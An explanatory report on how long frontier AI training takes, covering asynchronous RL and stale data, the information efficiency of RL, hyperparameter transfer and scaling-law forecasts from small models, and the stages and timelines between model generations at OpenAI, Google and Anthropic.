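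Asynchronous training removes the wait between steps. In most designs, some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights with whichever rollouts have finished. In Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 4,096 of 4,864 chips generated rollouts and the other 768 updated the weights.

Developers differ in how they handle a rollout that is still running when new weights arrive. Hu and colleagues keep several versions of the model running, so each rollout can finish with the version it started with. Sheng and colleagues let each group of chips fetch the latest weights whenever it is ready, and move slow rollouts onto a few groups so that the rest can update. Gao and colleagues manage every rollout separately, so that one failed environment doesn't delay the others.

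| Source | Method | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Partial rollouts | Synchronous training | 1.08–1.44 times the rollout throughput |
| Qin and colleagues | Better scheduling and faster decoding | Synchronous training | 1.44–2.04 times the rollout throughput |
| Hu and colleagues | Asynchronous training | Synchronous training | up to 2.12 times the overall throughput |
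| Gao and colleagues | Asynchronous training | Synchronous training | steps 2.05 times faster |
| Gao and colleagues | Asynchronous training | An earlier asynchronous system | steps 1.31 times faster |
| Sheng and colleagues | Asynchronous training | Earlier RL systems | up to 5.48 times the training throughput |

Asynchronous training increases throughput, the amount of work a cluster completes per hour, largely by giving idle chips something to do, so developers can't repeat these gains indefinitely. The smaller gain over an earlier asynchronous system suggests that much of the easy improvement comes from the initial switch to asynchronous training.

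Large developers have made that switch. DeepSeek (2026) says in its report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that it now uses asynchronous training for nearly all its RL. It describes two side effects: short rollouts finish first and so dominate the early batches, and some tokens come from outdated versions of the model. DeepSeek discards some early short rollouts, limits the share of outdated data, and excludes overly stale tokens from the gradient calculation.

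Faster decoding (token generation) shortens the rollout itself without making the data stale. In speculative decoding, a method that uses little compute guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks all the guesses in one pass. When the guesses are right, the model produces several tokens in little more than the time for one. Qin and colleagues based the guesses on other attempts at the same task, which often contain similar passages. In a simulation, using 15 other attempts raised the average output per pass from 1.70 tokens to 2.53. In their full system, speculative decoding improved performance by up to 1.3 times.

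In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov notes that slow rollouts on older chips lead to larger batches, and he expects newer inference hardware to allow more RL training steps.

Rollouts can also start short and get longer during training. Microsoft AI first capped them at 8,000 tokens and doubled the cap in stages to 128,000. At a constant generation speed, the longest rollouts at the beginning would take a sixteenth as long as those at the end.

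Developers can also split RL into parallel runs. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models separately, one for science and math, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on the specialists' rollouts and finished with a short round of RL. DeepSeek merges saved models from parallel runs and starts the next round of RL from the result. With extra chips, parallel runs let a developer train several skills in the time it takes to train one. They help less when one skill builds on another, because the model has to learn the first skill in an earlier round.

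### What stale data costs

Two studies from 2026 show that staleness can slow learning or stop it completely, but that much of the harm is avoidable.

In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) used different limits on staleness to train an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. During the first 400 steps, the model improved more slowly with higher limits, and most slowly with a limit of 8 updates. The eightfold time saving in the worked example is therefore optimistic, at least early in a run.

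Li and colleagues then separated the staleness that builds up while the model writes a rollout from the staleness that builds up while the finished rollout waits to be used in training. A long rollout inevitably becomes stale as the model writes it. But if the cluster produces rollouts faster than training uses them, finished rollouts pile up and become stale for no benefit. The team kept this backlog small by discarding some rollouts, preferably those that had waited longest or that the updated model had become much less (or more) likely to write.

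With this filter, the model needed 47.1% less chip time to match the results of synchronous training. Its average accuracy was 18.7% higher than that of unfiltered asynchronous training after the same amount of time. Asynchronous training can therefore be faster overall even though the model learns less from each update. But the best results came within three hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about staleness in weeks-long runs.

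Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that performance collapsed after about 160 steps when they used standard GRPO asynchronously on a 30-billion-parameter model. This happened partly because GRPO can't use any attempt in a group until the slowest one finishes, so the quick attempts become stale.

Their alternative uses one rollout per task and compares its score with a second model's prediction. It also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since it was generated. With these changes, training remained stable for about 1,000 steps. Adding only the rule for ignoring tokens also made GRPO stable, but it scored 27.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 29.8% for the full method. The collapse therefore came from one way of handling stale data and is not inevitable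 in asynchronous training. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used the full method in its RL training.

Some practitioners still prefer synchronous training. Qin and colleagues attribute this to better convergence and more stable rewards, and note that stale data also makes errors harder to trace and results harder to reproduce. Developers who train synchronously have to wait for the slowest rollout to finish.

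### How long RL runs last

Most disclosed RL runs are much shorter than the roughly three months that the largest known models took to train. The table includes three research papers from 2026. *Correctness vs Efficiency* studies RL for coding, *Beyond Reward Engineering* trains models to work with long texts, and *Anti-Length Shift* trains models to reason more concisely.

| Model and task | Chips | Steps | Duration | Source |
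|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, agentic coding | 256 H100 | 4,000 | 16 hours | *Correctness vs Efficiency* |
| 32B, reasoning | 256 H100 | 8,000 | 44 hours | *Correctness vs Efficiency* |
| 8B, long texts | 16 H100 | 100 | 50 hours | *Beyond Reward Engineering* |
| 32B, concise reasoning | 64 H800 | – | about 10 days | *Anti-Length Shift* |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, extra RL | 224 | – | 21 days | Ettinger and colleagues |
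| Hundreds of billions of parameters, for Alibaba's coding product Qoder | over 3,000 | – | one week | Gao and colleagues |

The number of steps alone is a poor guide to how long an RL run takes, because the time per step varies widely. Reported times range from about 14 seconds for agentic coding to 30 minutes for long texts, so 1,000 steps would take about 4 hours at the fastest speed and 3 weeks at the slowest. Some of the difference comes from the number of chips, and the papers may not count steps in the same way.

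The Qoder run is probably the closest to frontier practice, and it lasted only a week. Leading closed labs disclose little about their RL, and their runs may well be longer. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, predicted that developers would start new pretraining runs less often and spend longer on the RL that follows. Lambert also expected RL to be easier than pretraining to spread across data centers, because the chips generating rollouts need to communicate less often with those updating the weights.

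### The argument that longer tasks slow progress

Developers want models that can work on a task for hours or days. When they train directly on such tasks, each rollout uses more compute and takes longer to produce a single score.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates how much less information each token provides in RL than in pretraining. For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of new information, since the model can already partly predict it. In RL, a rollout on a task graded only as success or failure provides at most 1 bit. Ord estimates that rollouts for early reasoning models were over 10,000 tokens long, which means less than 0.0001 bits per token. For the longest tasks that models could manage in 2025, he guesses about a million tokens, or less than 0.000001 bits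 per token.

The maximum of 1 bit applies only when the model succeeds half the time. With a success rate of p, the average information per rollout is

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which gives 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 99%. A model therefore gets little feedback from tasks it almost always fails, or from practicing a task it can already do in order to become more reliable.

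Larger batches make up for some of this. Microsoft AI trained on up to 12,000 rollouts per batch, which could provide up to 12,000 bits if each rollout had only two possible scores. The largest pretraining batches for Llama 3.1 405B held 16 million tokens, or about 48 million bits at Ord's rate. By these figures, a pretraining update provides about 4,000 times as many bits as an RL update, a much smaller gap than the one per token.

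Ord lists several reasons not to take the figures too literally. They are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from pretraining data than the limit allows. Information also varies in value, since whether a program works usually matters more to users than the exact wording of an old forum comment. Finally, a developer can give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a more detailed score.

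The delay is a separate problem because more compute doesn't solve it. Ord cites a finding by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. METR measures length by how long a task takes a person. If rollout times grew at the same rate, a one-hour rollout would take eight hours after 21 months. Keeping the same pace of updates would then require eight times as much staleness or much faster decoding.

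### Why no slowdown was visible by 2026

In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, published in spring 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a prize for the best answers to questions including why progress had not slowed as this argument predicts. He gave two reasons to expect a slowdown: longer tasks provide less feedback per unit of compute, and developers had already increased RL compute by several orders of magnitude, which they could not immediately repeat. Yet progress still seemed fast and was possibly speeding up.

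RL started from a very small share of compute. DeepSeek-V3's entire post-training in 2024 used under 0.2% of its chip-hours. A developer in that position could increase RL compute about 500-fold before it matched the rest of training. That increase is enough to offset a large drop in feedback per token, but a developer can make it only once. The leading companies may already have done so. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that companies now use more compute for RL than for pretraining. This is weak evidence, because his stated source was what people say on Twitter.

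Once RL takes up a large share of compute, its compute can grow only about as fast as the total. The largest runs have been growing about 5-fold a year, while task length, doubling every seven months, grows about 3.3-fold. If rollouts lengthen in proportion and models stay the same size, developers can run about 1.5 times as many rollouts each year. If models also grow 2.2-fold a year, each token takes more compute, and the number of rollouts falls by about a third each year. On this argument, compute would slow progress moderately rather than stop it suddenly, and whether it slows progress at all depends on how quickly models grow.

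Better efficiency also helps explain why longer tasks haven't slowed AI progress. Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests that fixing mistakes in training software could outweigh the extra cost of longer tasks. One such mistake reportedly occurred in an early GPT-4 run, which added many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise. Goedecke has no measurements of the gains from such fixes, but the gains from better RL systems are documented. If the cost of a rollout doubles every seven months, a twofold gain offsets seven months of growth and a 5.5-fold gain offsets about 17 months. Developers would have to keep finding improvements of similar size to offset further growth.

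Models may also learn long tasks without training on many of them. Lambert argues that RL makes models more reliable at the short steps that make up a long task, such as running a search or editing a file, and that developers then let the model work for longer. As evidence, Lambert cites OpenAI's description of Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web sources. OpenAI said it trained the model on tasks involving a browser and programming tools, using the same methods as for its first reasoning model.

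If skills transfer this way, task length could grow much faster than rollout length, and the delay would matter less. The public evidence is mixed. Microsoft AI found that its model could handle tasks in a computer terminal without specific training on them, which is evidence of transfer to a new kind of task, not to longer tasks. DeepSeek found that raising the maximum length of its training contexts to a million tokens kept improving results on extremely long tasks, so training on short tasks apparently wasn't enough to get the full benefit.

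Denser feedback could let models learn more from each of the long rollouts that remain. The second model in Hou and colleagues' method predicts the final score at each point in a rollout, so training can reward or penalize individual actions. Developers can also use what one model learns through RL to train others. Microsoft AI reports that about a million of a specialist's successful rollouts are enough to train another model to match it. In that stage the model learns from every token, as in pretraining, instead of from one score per rollout. The specialist still has to discover the behavior through RL, but other models can then learn it quickly.

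Progress may also have slowed in ways that are hard to see. Goedecke argues that people struggle to judge models about as capable as themselves, and that traits such as persistence can make a model much more useful without making it more intelligent. Ord suspects that RL produces deep but narrow skills. Developers train most heavily in areas such as math and coding, where benchmarks are also common, so test scores could rise faster than abilities in other areas.

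The most convincing explanation for the timing is that RL grew from a small base, helped by more efficient systems, but neither factor can offset longer tasks forever. The disclosed runs also suggest that many developers had time to run RL for longer. Extending a week of RL to three months would allow about 13 times as many updates at the same speed.

The delay would be much harder to avoid in tasks that depend on the physical world. According to Lambert, feedback on scientific and robotics tasks can take hours or days. A developer could run many laboratory experiments in parallel, but if each took a week and training allowed a staleness of 8 updates, 1,000 updates would still take about two and a half years.

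## Using small models to predict large runs

Developers have to choose many settings, or hyperparameters, before a training run begins. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each gradient step moves the weights. The model learns slowly if the rate is too low, but a rate that is too high can make training diverge, meaning the loss shoots up and doesn't recover.

Trial and error at full size would take far too long. Trying five learning rates one after another, at three months per run, would take 15 months. Running all five at once on the same cluster would take just as long, because each run would have only a fifth of the chips.

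Small models make the search practical. A developer could test 20 settings on models that each need a three-hundredth of the compute. With a twentieth of the cluster for each model, all 20 tests would finish together in

90 days × 20 ÷ 300 = 6 days

Tests on small models don't depend on one another, so developers could run more of them at once if they had more chips. But these tests help only if the settings that work best for a small model also work well for a large one.

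### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A model's width is how many numbers each layer uses to represent a token. Under standard settings, wider models need lower learning rates. Yang, Hu and colleagues explained why and proposed a remedy in *Tensor Programs V* (2022).

Each output of a layer is a sum with one term per unit of width. In a new model the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Developers choose the size of the initial weights to account for this. A gradient step changes all the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of canceling.

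A tiny model with two layers of weights, u and v, shows the effect:

output = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) × input

Under standard settings, each u starts with a size of about 1 and each v with a size of about 1/√n. One gradient step adds θ × u to each v and θ × v to each u, where θ depends on the error. The new sum then includes

θ × (u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) ≈ θ × n

The same learning rate therefore moves the output 16 times as far in a model of width 4,096 as in one of width 256.

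Lowering the learning rate for the whole model would prevent this, but some layers would then barely learn. For example, the word embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, change by the same amount per step at any width, so they don't need a lower rate. Maximal update parametrization (muP) therefore adjusts each type of layer separately. With the Adam optimizer, it makes the learning rate for hidden and output layers inversely proportional to width and keeps the rate for the input layer the same. It also starts the output weights smaller. The best base learning rate then stays nearly constant as models get wider, so a developer can find it on a narrow model.

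Yang and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They cut its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and trained this small model 467 times with random settings. Of these runs, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion. About a fifth diverged. The team then trained the full model on 300 billion tokens with the best settings. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the search cost

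40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) ÷ (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.07

or 7% of the compute for the full run. Even the longer trials each used only about a three-thousandth of it.

The tuned model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. It roughly matched the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks. The comparison with the rerun isn't entirely fair, because the rerun accidentally used an older method of tracking word positions. The tuned model also used more precise arithmetic, which the team adopted after its first attempts diverged.

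### Longer runs, sparse models and newer optimizers

Commercial developers probably use similar methods. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and that configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that xAI used muP.

But their experiments challenge the usual explanation of why muP works. The theory assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the weights do, by a factor that grows with width. When the team trained Llama-style models, this was true only briefly at the start. For the rest of training, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, kept the relative size of updates similar in narrow and wide models. This worked only if the decay didn't weaken along with the learning rate in wider models, whereas standard weight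 decay does. muP mostly made the start of training gentler, and the team could largely replace it with a different warmup schedule. Transfer across width does work, but a developer who followed the original theory too closely could get poor results in a long run.

In 2022, the theory covered only width, and the evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time came from small experiments. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) combined rules for all four. Under these rules, the learning rate falls with the square root of the amount of data, so a run on 100 times as many tokens with the same batch size would use a tenth of the rate. The team, mostly from Apple, tuned a model with 50 million parameters and reused its settings, without further tuning, on a larger model trained with about 600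 times the compute. Choosing separate settings for each type of layer, rather than one setting throughout, made training 2.3 times faster at 50 million parameters but only 1.32 times faster for the larger model.

Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to transfer hyperparameters from small models to large ones because they can grow by adding experts as well as by getting wider. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that the best learning rate rose only slightly as models got wider. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) found that learning rates and initial weight sizes transferred when the small and large models had the same sparsity and trained on the same number of tokens.

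In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) went beyond both conditions to train a model for the Korean company Kakao. The model had 155 billion parameters, used 17 billion of them for each token, and trained on 10 trillion tokens with the Muon optimizer. To choose its learning rate, the team trained a model a quarter as wide five times, each time on about 500 billion tokens with a different rate. The best rate fell as the number of tokens grew. The team fitted a line to this trend between 255 and 502 billion tokens and extended it 20-fold.

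The full run had no spikes in loss, which suggests that the learning rate was not too high. It could still have been too low, but checking this by testing other rates at full size would have taken too much compute. Kim and colleagues say that the full run used 98 times as much compute as the five small runs together, but their parameter and token counts imply a ratio of about 20. The 98 figure is close to the ratio for a single small run. At a ratio of 20, the search would have used about 5% as much compute as the full run, similar to the figure for GPT-3.

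Poor transfer can also make a good method look bad. Some teams had found that Muon needed half as much compute as AdamW, while others saw its advantage nearly disappear above a billion parameters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspected that the larger models had been trained with badly chosen settings. They found that the gain vanished as models grew if the scaling rules were wrong, but that with the right rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo trained about 1.4 times faster than AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

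Small errors matter here because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute.

### Predicting the loss

Before committing a cluster for months, a developer also wants to know how good the finished model will be. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the usual formula for a forecast, a power law with a floor:

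L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A and α determine how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The developer fits L∞, A and α to small runs, then plugs in the large run's compute to predict its loss.

In the illustrative example below, the first three rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

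| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.75 | – |
| 10²¹ | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 10²² | 2.30 | 0.20 |
| 10²³ | 2.14 | 0.16 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.01 | 0.13 |

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in compute produces a drop in loss 80% as large as the previous one, so the loss approaches a minimum of 1.5.

If the third measurement had been 2.31 instead of 2.30, the forecast for 10²⁴ FLOP would have been 2.06. This error of 0.01 in one small run would have shifted the forecast by more than the large run's loss would change if its compute were halved. Real forecasts use many more runs, which reduces this problem, but uncertainty still grows with the gap in compute between the small runs and the large one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* also warns that changes in the data or the training method can change the curve itself.

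The best-known early forecast was for GPT-4. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the model's final loss on its internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

Outsiders had no way to check those forecasts in advance. Marin, an open project that trains language models, has since published some of its forecasts before the results were known. Marin's model description *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* reports that the project predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%. The forecast was based on smaller runs that used 300 times less compute than the large one, which took 10²³ FLOP. The project also forecast a loss of 2.252 for a sparse 129-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute.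 *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the model had a lower loss than forecast.

A later Marin run was harder to predict. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts of its loss at 14 points during training. The project's own scaling law, fitted only to smaller runs, was off by 0.058 on average, or about 2.5%. Using Qiu and colleagues' conversion, an error that large can correspond to half the compute. A neural network designed to make predictions from tables of data was off by 0.022, but it was also given five measurements from the first 4% of the large run. Without them, its average error was 0.079, worse than the scaling law's. The run crashed in September 2026 with under 15% of training complete, so the forecasts for its final loss remain untested.

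Forecasts can also cover changes in the training data. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters, including on data mixtures not used for the fit. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%.

The minimum size of the small models is less certain. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold for models with only a few million parameters if researchers tune each model rigorously. An earlier survey cited in the paper found that estimates from small models were unreliable and hard to reproduce. Careful tuning may explain part of the difference, because a badly tuned small model distorts the curve that developers extrapolate.

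### Predicting the results of RL

RL needs a different curve, because the usual measure is the share of tasks the model gets right, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve rises slowly at first, then steepens and levels off.

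The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours. Its largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems for 100,000 chip-hours. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours, and the second half of the run followed the prediction closely. For a larger sparse model, the team fitted the curve to the first 16,000 chip-hours and predicted the results up to 45,000.

These forecasts extend a run by only a factor of two or three, while Marin predicted a run 300 times larger than the ones it had fitted. They also rely on data from the early part of the same run, so the developer has to complete a third or a half of the training before making them. They are more useful for choosing a method. Khatri and colleagues, for example, compared versions of their final recipe in runs of 16,000 chip-hours, about a sixth of the largest run.

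The shape of the curve is still uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the curve usually levels off only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Until then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well, but it has no ceiling, so it gives a different forecast for later in training. In the study's tests, forecasts for math were reliable up to twice the compute, while those for coding and planning varied more.

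### When small runs mislead

Developers can't tell from a good forecast of the loss what the model will be able to do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over all tokens hides useful information, and that no simple family of curves fits every task. Scores improve steadily with compute on only some benchmarks.

Direct forecasts of benchmark scores can work over small increases in compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit, with an average error below 3 percentage points. But the fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing, because their results were too noisy. If every small model scores close to random guessing, this method has no usable data to fit.

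Some methods also do well only at small scale. Khatri and colleagues found that RL methods that looked better with little compute could end up worse with more because their performance had a lower ceiling. Many popular techniques mainly affected how fast performance improved, but a few changes raised the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from a success rate of 52% to 61%. Comparing fitted ceilings as well as early scores helps developers avoid choosing the wrong method, but the ceiling is the hardest part of the curve to estimate before performance starts to level off.

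Other problems appear only in longer or larger runs. In the same study, some choices made training unstable beyond about 4,000 chip-hours. The divergences in the GPT-3 experiment occurred despite a search of 467 small runs. They came from numbers too small for the 16-bit format to represent, and Yang and colleagues suspected that the aggressive settings found by the search were partly responsible.

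Small models can still help after such a failure. When a model of width 8,192 diverged partway through training, the team trained a model of width 256 with equivalent settings, and it diverged too. In the small model, they found that some of the values used to compute attention (how strongly each token draws on the others) had grown out of control, and they later confirmed the same cause in the large one. In another project, a model with 6 billion parameters kept failing partway through training. Researchers reproduced the problem in a model with 100 million parameters and fixed it by searching for better settings at that size. Diagnosing a fault this way is much faster than rerunning the large model, as long as the fault comes from the settings and not the hardware.

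### Preparing and running GPT-4.5

In a 2025 OpenAI video, members of the team that trained GPT-4.5 discussed the project. Their account of how a leading company prepares for a large run is unusually detailed, although it gives few numbers.

The GPT-4.5 project began about two years before the model's release, when OpenAI knew a large new cluster was coming. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-written notes with quotations, work on the model started about a year before the training run. Much of that year went into what the team called de-risking runs. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how the team started from a trusted configuration close to GPT-4's and added changes one at a time to see whether each gain persisted as the models got larger. Some of these test runs were themselves very large.

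The scaling laws held up. In *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated excerpts from the discussion, one team member names predictable test loss as a defining feature of the GPT series. But the team was surprised by how differently some parts of its method scaled, and the finished model had subtle abilities that nobody had predicted.

The preparation was much less successful at predicting how fast the hardware and software would run. OpenAI launched the run with unresolved problems because fixing them all first would have delayed it too long. The team had to combine several clusters, and new hardware failed often in the early stages. At one point the estimated time to completion was around two years, but it fell to a manageable length as engineers fixed the main problems during the run.

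One bug caused a crash only once every hundred to thousand steps, which made it easy to dismiss. When engineers voted on the likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct one, a fault in the basic summation function of PyTorch, a widely used software library. Fixing it also removed several symptoms that had seemed unrelated. A test run of a few hundred steps could easily have missed a crash that rare, and a small model might never have triggered it.

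GPT-4.5 is a single case, and the account comes from people recalling their own success. Still, it matches the published experiments. Small runs predicted the average loss well, but they were less reliable for individual abilities and for faults that depend on cluster size.

### How much time prediction saves

Prediction from small models mainly reduces the number of full runs each generation needs. If a developer had to do three full runs of three months each to find good settings, a generation would require nine months of training. When settings found on small models transfer reliably to the full-size model, it requires only three months, plus the time for the smaller tests. Some of those tests have to run one after another, because the results of one determine what to try next, and the largest take up much of a cluster.

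Forecasts also let a developer stop a three-month run within days if the loss after 5% of training is higher than predicted. The Marin forecasts suggest that early measurements from the large run improve predictions for the rest of it, at least over the next 10% of training.

The final run gets shorter only if better settings let the model learn faster. A 1.4-fold gain, like the one Qiu and colleagues measured for newer optimizers, would cut a 90-day run to about 64 days for the same result. But they measured that gain on models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and developers usually use such gains to train a better model rather than to shorten the run. Even with a perfect forecast of the finished model's loss, a developer would still need the final run to produce the model's weights.

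## What fills the time between model generations

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly three years after it published GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 95 days, about 9% of that gap. How far training time limits progress therefore depends on what developers do with the rest of the time and how much of it they could skip.

### New base models and updates

Here, a model generation means a model built on a newly pretrained base model. Many releases are instead updates, which developers make by giving an existing base model more post-training, or smaller and cheaper versions of an existing model.

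Release dates don't show whether a model was built on a new base model. Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026), a page by an independent AI analyst, lists eight main OpenAI models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is one every 56 days on average, far too fast for consecutive three-month runs. The page quotes the company describing a new base model for only one of the eight, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called "a new pre-train". The latest gap between base models was probably the 133 days from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. When Astra came out, Gizmodo noted two other intervals, about a year since GPT-5 and two months since the last update to GPT-5.6.

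Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much new training went into a model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) calls the model "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series", which sounds like an update. But Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several data center buildings, which a developer would hardly need to do for a light revision.

In the table below, "known" means the developer has described a new pretraining run, and "likely" means the name, the architecture or an outside report suggests one.

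| Developer | Model | Release | New pretraining? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Known | OpenAI's account of its training |
| | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Likely | OpenAI called it a new model trained end to end |
| | GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | Known | The team's account of the run |
| | GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Undisclosed | – |
| | GPT-5.1 to 5.4 | Nov 2025 – Mar 2026 | Undisclosed | Four releases in under four months |
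| | GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | Known | Brockman's statement |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | Undisclosed | – |
| | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | Likely | OpenAI credits its pretraining research |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | Undisclosed | – |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | Dec 2023 | Known | First of its series |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb 2024 | Likely | New architecture |
| | Gemini 2.0 | Dec 2024 | Likely | New series |
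| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Likely | Training across several buildings |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Likely | New series |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 2026 | Known | Google's statement in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | Mar 2024 | Likely | New series |
| | Claude 4 | May 2025 | Likely | New series |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | Likely | New class of model |
| | Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | Undisclosed | Same class as Mythos |
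| | Claude Fable 5.1 | By early Sep 2026 | Undisclosed | – |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 2026 | Undisclosed | – |

The evidence that GPT-6 Astra has a new base model is indirect. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model a new generation and credits years of research on pretraining, RL and alignment. That description would also be true of a model that shared GPT-5.5's base, though it would be an odd one to choose. Anthropic's models are the hardest to classify. Fable 5 may well share a base model with Mythos Preview, and the two later Fable models may be updates to Fable 5.

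### The stages of a cycle

To produce a new generation, a developer has to build or rent a cluster, choose a design and test it in small runs, then pretrain, post-train, evaluate and release the model. GPT-4 is the best-known historical case. Among recent models, GPT-5.5, known internally as Spud, has one of the fuller public records. Thompson collects most of the dates.

| Stage | GPT-4 | GPT-5.5 |
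|---|---|---|
| Building the cluster | – | First racks of chips in Abilene, Texas, in June 2025, if it trained there |
| Research and preparation | – | "Maybe two years' worth of research" (Brockman) |
| Pretraining | About 95 days, ending in August 2022 | Ended in March 2026, length undisclosed |
| Post-training and evaluation | 195 to 225 days | 30 to 53 days |
| Release | March 14, 2023 | April 23, 2026 |

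It isn't certain that GPT-5.5 trained in Abilene. On March 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training a model there that he hoped would be the best in the world. Thompson takes this to mean GPT-6, but GPT-5.5 was still in training at about that time, so Altman may have meant GPT-5.5. By March 24, Altman had told staff that pretraining was finished and that a very strong model would follow in a few weeks.

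For GPT-4, the stages after pretraining took about twice as long as pretraining. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI had shortened them by roughly five to six months, which is longer than a typical pretraining run.

This comparison has only two cases, and they differ in important ways. GPT-4 was a large jump over anything OpenAI had released, while by the time of GPT-5.5, the company had post-trained and evaluated several GPT-5 models and could reuse much of that work. Still, other recent models fit the shorter figure. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and selected outside organizations had access in April. Thompson estimates that GPT-6 Astra's pretraining ended around July, which would be one to two months before its release on September 3.

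### Stages that can overlap

A developer can start one stage before finishing the previous one. In July 2025, OpenAI said it was already running early training jobs in Abilene, a month after the first racks arrived and before most of the planned capacity was in place.

Work on different generations also overlaps. In July 2026, Google was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners when it revealed that pretraining for the next generation was under way, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). The parts of Gemini 4's design that Google had to settle before pretraining therefore can't have depended much on what partners found in Gemini 3.5 Pro.

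Within a single generation, post-training can overlap with evaluation and use. OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal version of Astra on August 1, 2026, 33 days before the release, and Altman had been demonstrating the model to officials in Washington that week. Judging by Thompson's dates, RL was still going on in late August. OpenAI could therefore find many of Astra's strengths and dangers well before the final weights existed.

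Some evaluation still has to wait for the final weights, because every round of training changes the model and makes tests of earlier versions weaker evidence about the one users will get. A developer can prepare the final tests in advance, but it also has to allow time for repairs after running them, since a serious problem may require more training and another round of tests.

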